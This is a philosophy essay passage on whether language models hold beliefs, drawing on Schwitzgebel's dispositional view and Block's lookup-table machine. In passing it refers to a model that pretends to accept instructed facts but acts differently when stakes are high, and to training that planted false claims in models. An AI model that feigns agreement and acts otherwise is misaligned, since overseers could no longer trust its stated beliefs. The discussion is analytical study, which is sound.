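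Statements about feelings are harder to assess because there is no record to compare them with. But it is still possible to ask whether a model has a belief* that it is conscious. It would have to say so across many wordings of the prompt, draw the obvious conclusions, and keep to them unless given new evidence. A model that claims consciousness only while playing a particular character, and denies it in its usual role, meets few of these conditions outside that character. Meeting them all would establish that the model has the belief*, but not that the belief* is true.

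On Schwitzgebel's view, an entity with no conscious experience can be at most an in-between believer. This has the odd consequence that such an entity cannot fully believe anything, including that it is conscious. It could say that it was conscious, and could have a false belief* about it, but it could not be fully mistaken in the way a person can.

### Block's machine

Sutradhar and Roger say that they cannot determine from behaviour alone whether a model believes a fact about its own situation or is going along with what it was told. Observing more behaviour would often help, because a model that is only going along with its instructions may act differently when the stakes are high, as the pretending model did. But if no test of any kind would reveal a difference, would there still be something for the observer to get wrong?

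Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that a machine could converse as well as an intelligent person without being intelligent. Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could fit within the limit. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Block thought this machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its conversation belonged to the programmers.

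Block's example was about intelligence, but it applies equally well to belief. The machine might say that there is milk in the fridge, plan a breakfast that needs milk and express surprise if the judge says that the fridge is empty. Each reply comes from a separate entry on the list, and nothing inside the machine connects the replies. Like the program described earlier that stores a recommendation for every situation, the machine seems to behave like a believer without having beliefs.

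One reply is that no such machine could exist. Suppose the judge can choose among 1,000 sensible sentences at each turn and the conversation lasts 20 turns. The programmers would need responses for 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, different conversations, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine only to be conceivable, because he was arguing about what intelligence is. But the reply matters a great deal for what behaviour can show in practice, because any system small enough to build must produce most of its responses by a method that needs less storage, and that method has to exploit connections between conversations.

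A language model with 70 billion weights cannot store 10⁶⁰ separate replies, so it cannot be Block's machine. It could still store stock answers to common questions, and a model that had only memorised "450°F" as the reply to questions about cakes would resemble a small part of that machine. But the planted claims also affected estimates of bakery budgets, and models trained only on English documents gave the same answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. These results are evidence against memorised replies, although they don't show that the models believe the claims.

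Another reply is to accept that the machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel points out that behaviourists and interpretationists are committed to something just as strange. On their views, a solid balsa wood figure would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always behaved exactly like someone who believed it. He thinks such a figure is physically impossible but conceivable. He has no strong objection to a purely behavioural account, but his own view does not commit him to saying that the balsa figure or Block's machine believes. If they have no experiences, they lack an important part of the pattern and are in-between cases of belief at best, though they could still be clear cases of belief*.

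This does not satisfy a representationalist, who thinks the machine lacks beliefs because of how it produces its replies, regardless of what it may feel. Schwitzgebel gives several arguments against making belief depend on inner workings. In one, he imagines an alien much like Rudolfo, except that its mind is known to have a completely different structure from ours. He thinks that if the alien acted and felt just like a human who found plaid dungarees hideous, most people would say it believed they were hideous. He also thinks they would deny that belief to a creature built just like us that had none of the relevant dispositions.

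He also argues from the purpose of the word "belief". Suppose we reserved "belief" for creatures with our inner workings and used "schmelief" for creatures with the same dispositions but different inner workings. We would soon need a third word to cover both, since we usually care about what others will do, feel and conclude. That word would be more useful than the other two, and we would use it for a new acquaintance whose inner workings we knew nothing about.

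These arguments are strong when the whole pattern is present but weaker when it has gaps, because then we often need to know how the system works to predict what it will do next. Knowing why the model rejects the inverse cube law in essays would help the physics teacher a great deal, since the reason might show whether it will also reject the law in a laboratory report.

### Whether belief requires experience

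Schwitzgebel gives two reasons for including experience in the pattern. First, conflicting experience makes us doubt that someone holds a belief even when their behaviour fits it, as with the man who secretly delights in plaid dungarees. He expects intuitions to be divided when there is no experience at all, as with the "zombies" of philosophical thought experiments, which behave like people but feel nothing. Second, we care about what goes on in other people's minds as well as what they do. Someone who wants to know what a friend thinks of her new boyfriend's dungarees also wants to know what the friend is thinking when she politely says nothing.

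Schwitzgebel can answer the objection that people keep most of their beliefs while asleep or thinking about something else, because he requires only dispositions to have experiences. A sleeping person is still disposed to be surprised if she wakes up and finds that the bridge is open. A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to test whether an AI system has such dispositions. Schwitzgebel expects disagreement about machine consciousness to last a long time, because any test will depend on assumptions that some researchers reasonably reject.

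Schwitzgebel thinks people will start saying that robots have beliefs before anyone has settled whether they do. For example, a robot that helps nurses might leave some pills in a drawer, and someone might move them while it is away. When the patient's dose is due, the robot goes to the drawer, says that the pills are supposed to be there and asks whether anyone has moved them. The people working with it will say that it thought the pills were in the drawer, because that explains where it went and what it said. Strictly, they should say that it believed* this, which leaves open whether it feels anything, but Schwitzgebel expects them to drop the asterisk. "Belief" would then come to mean what "belief*" means now, and people who wanted to ask whether the robot felt anything would need a different word.
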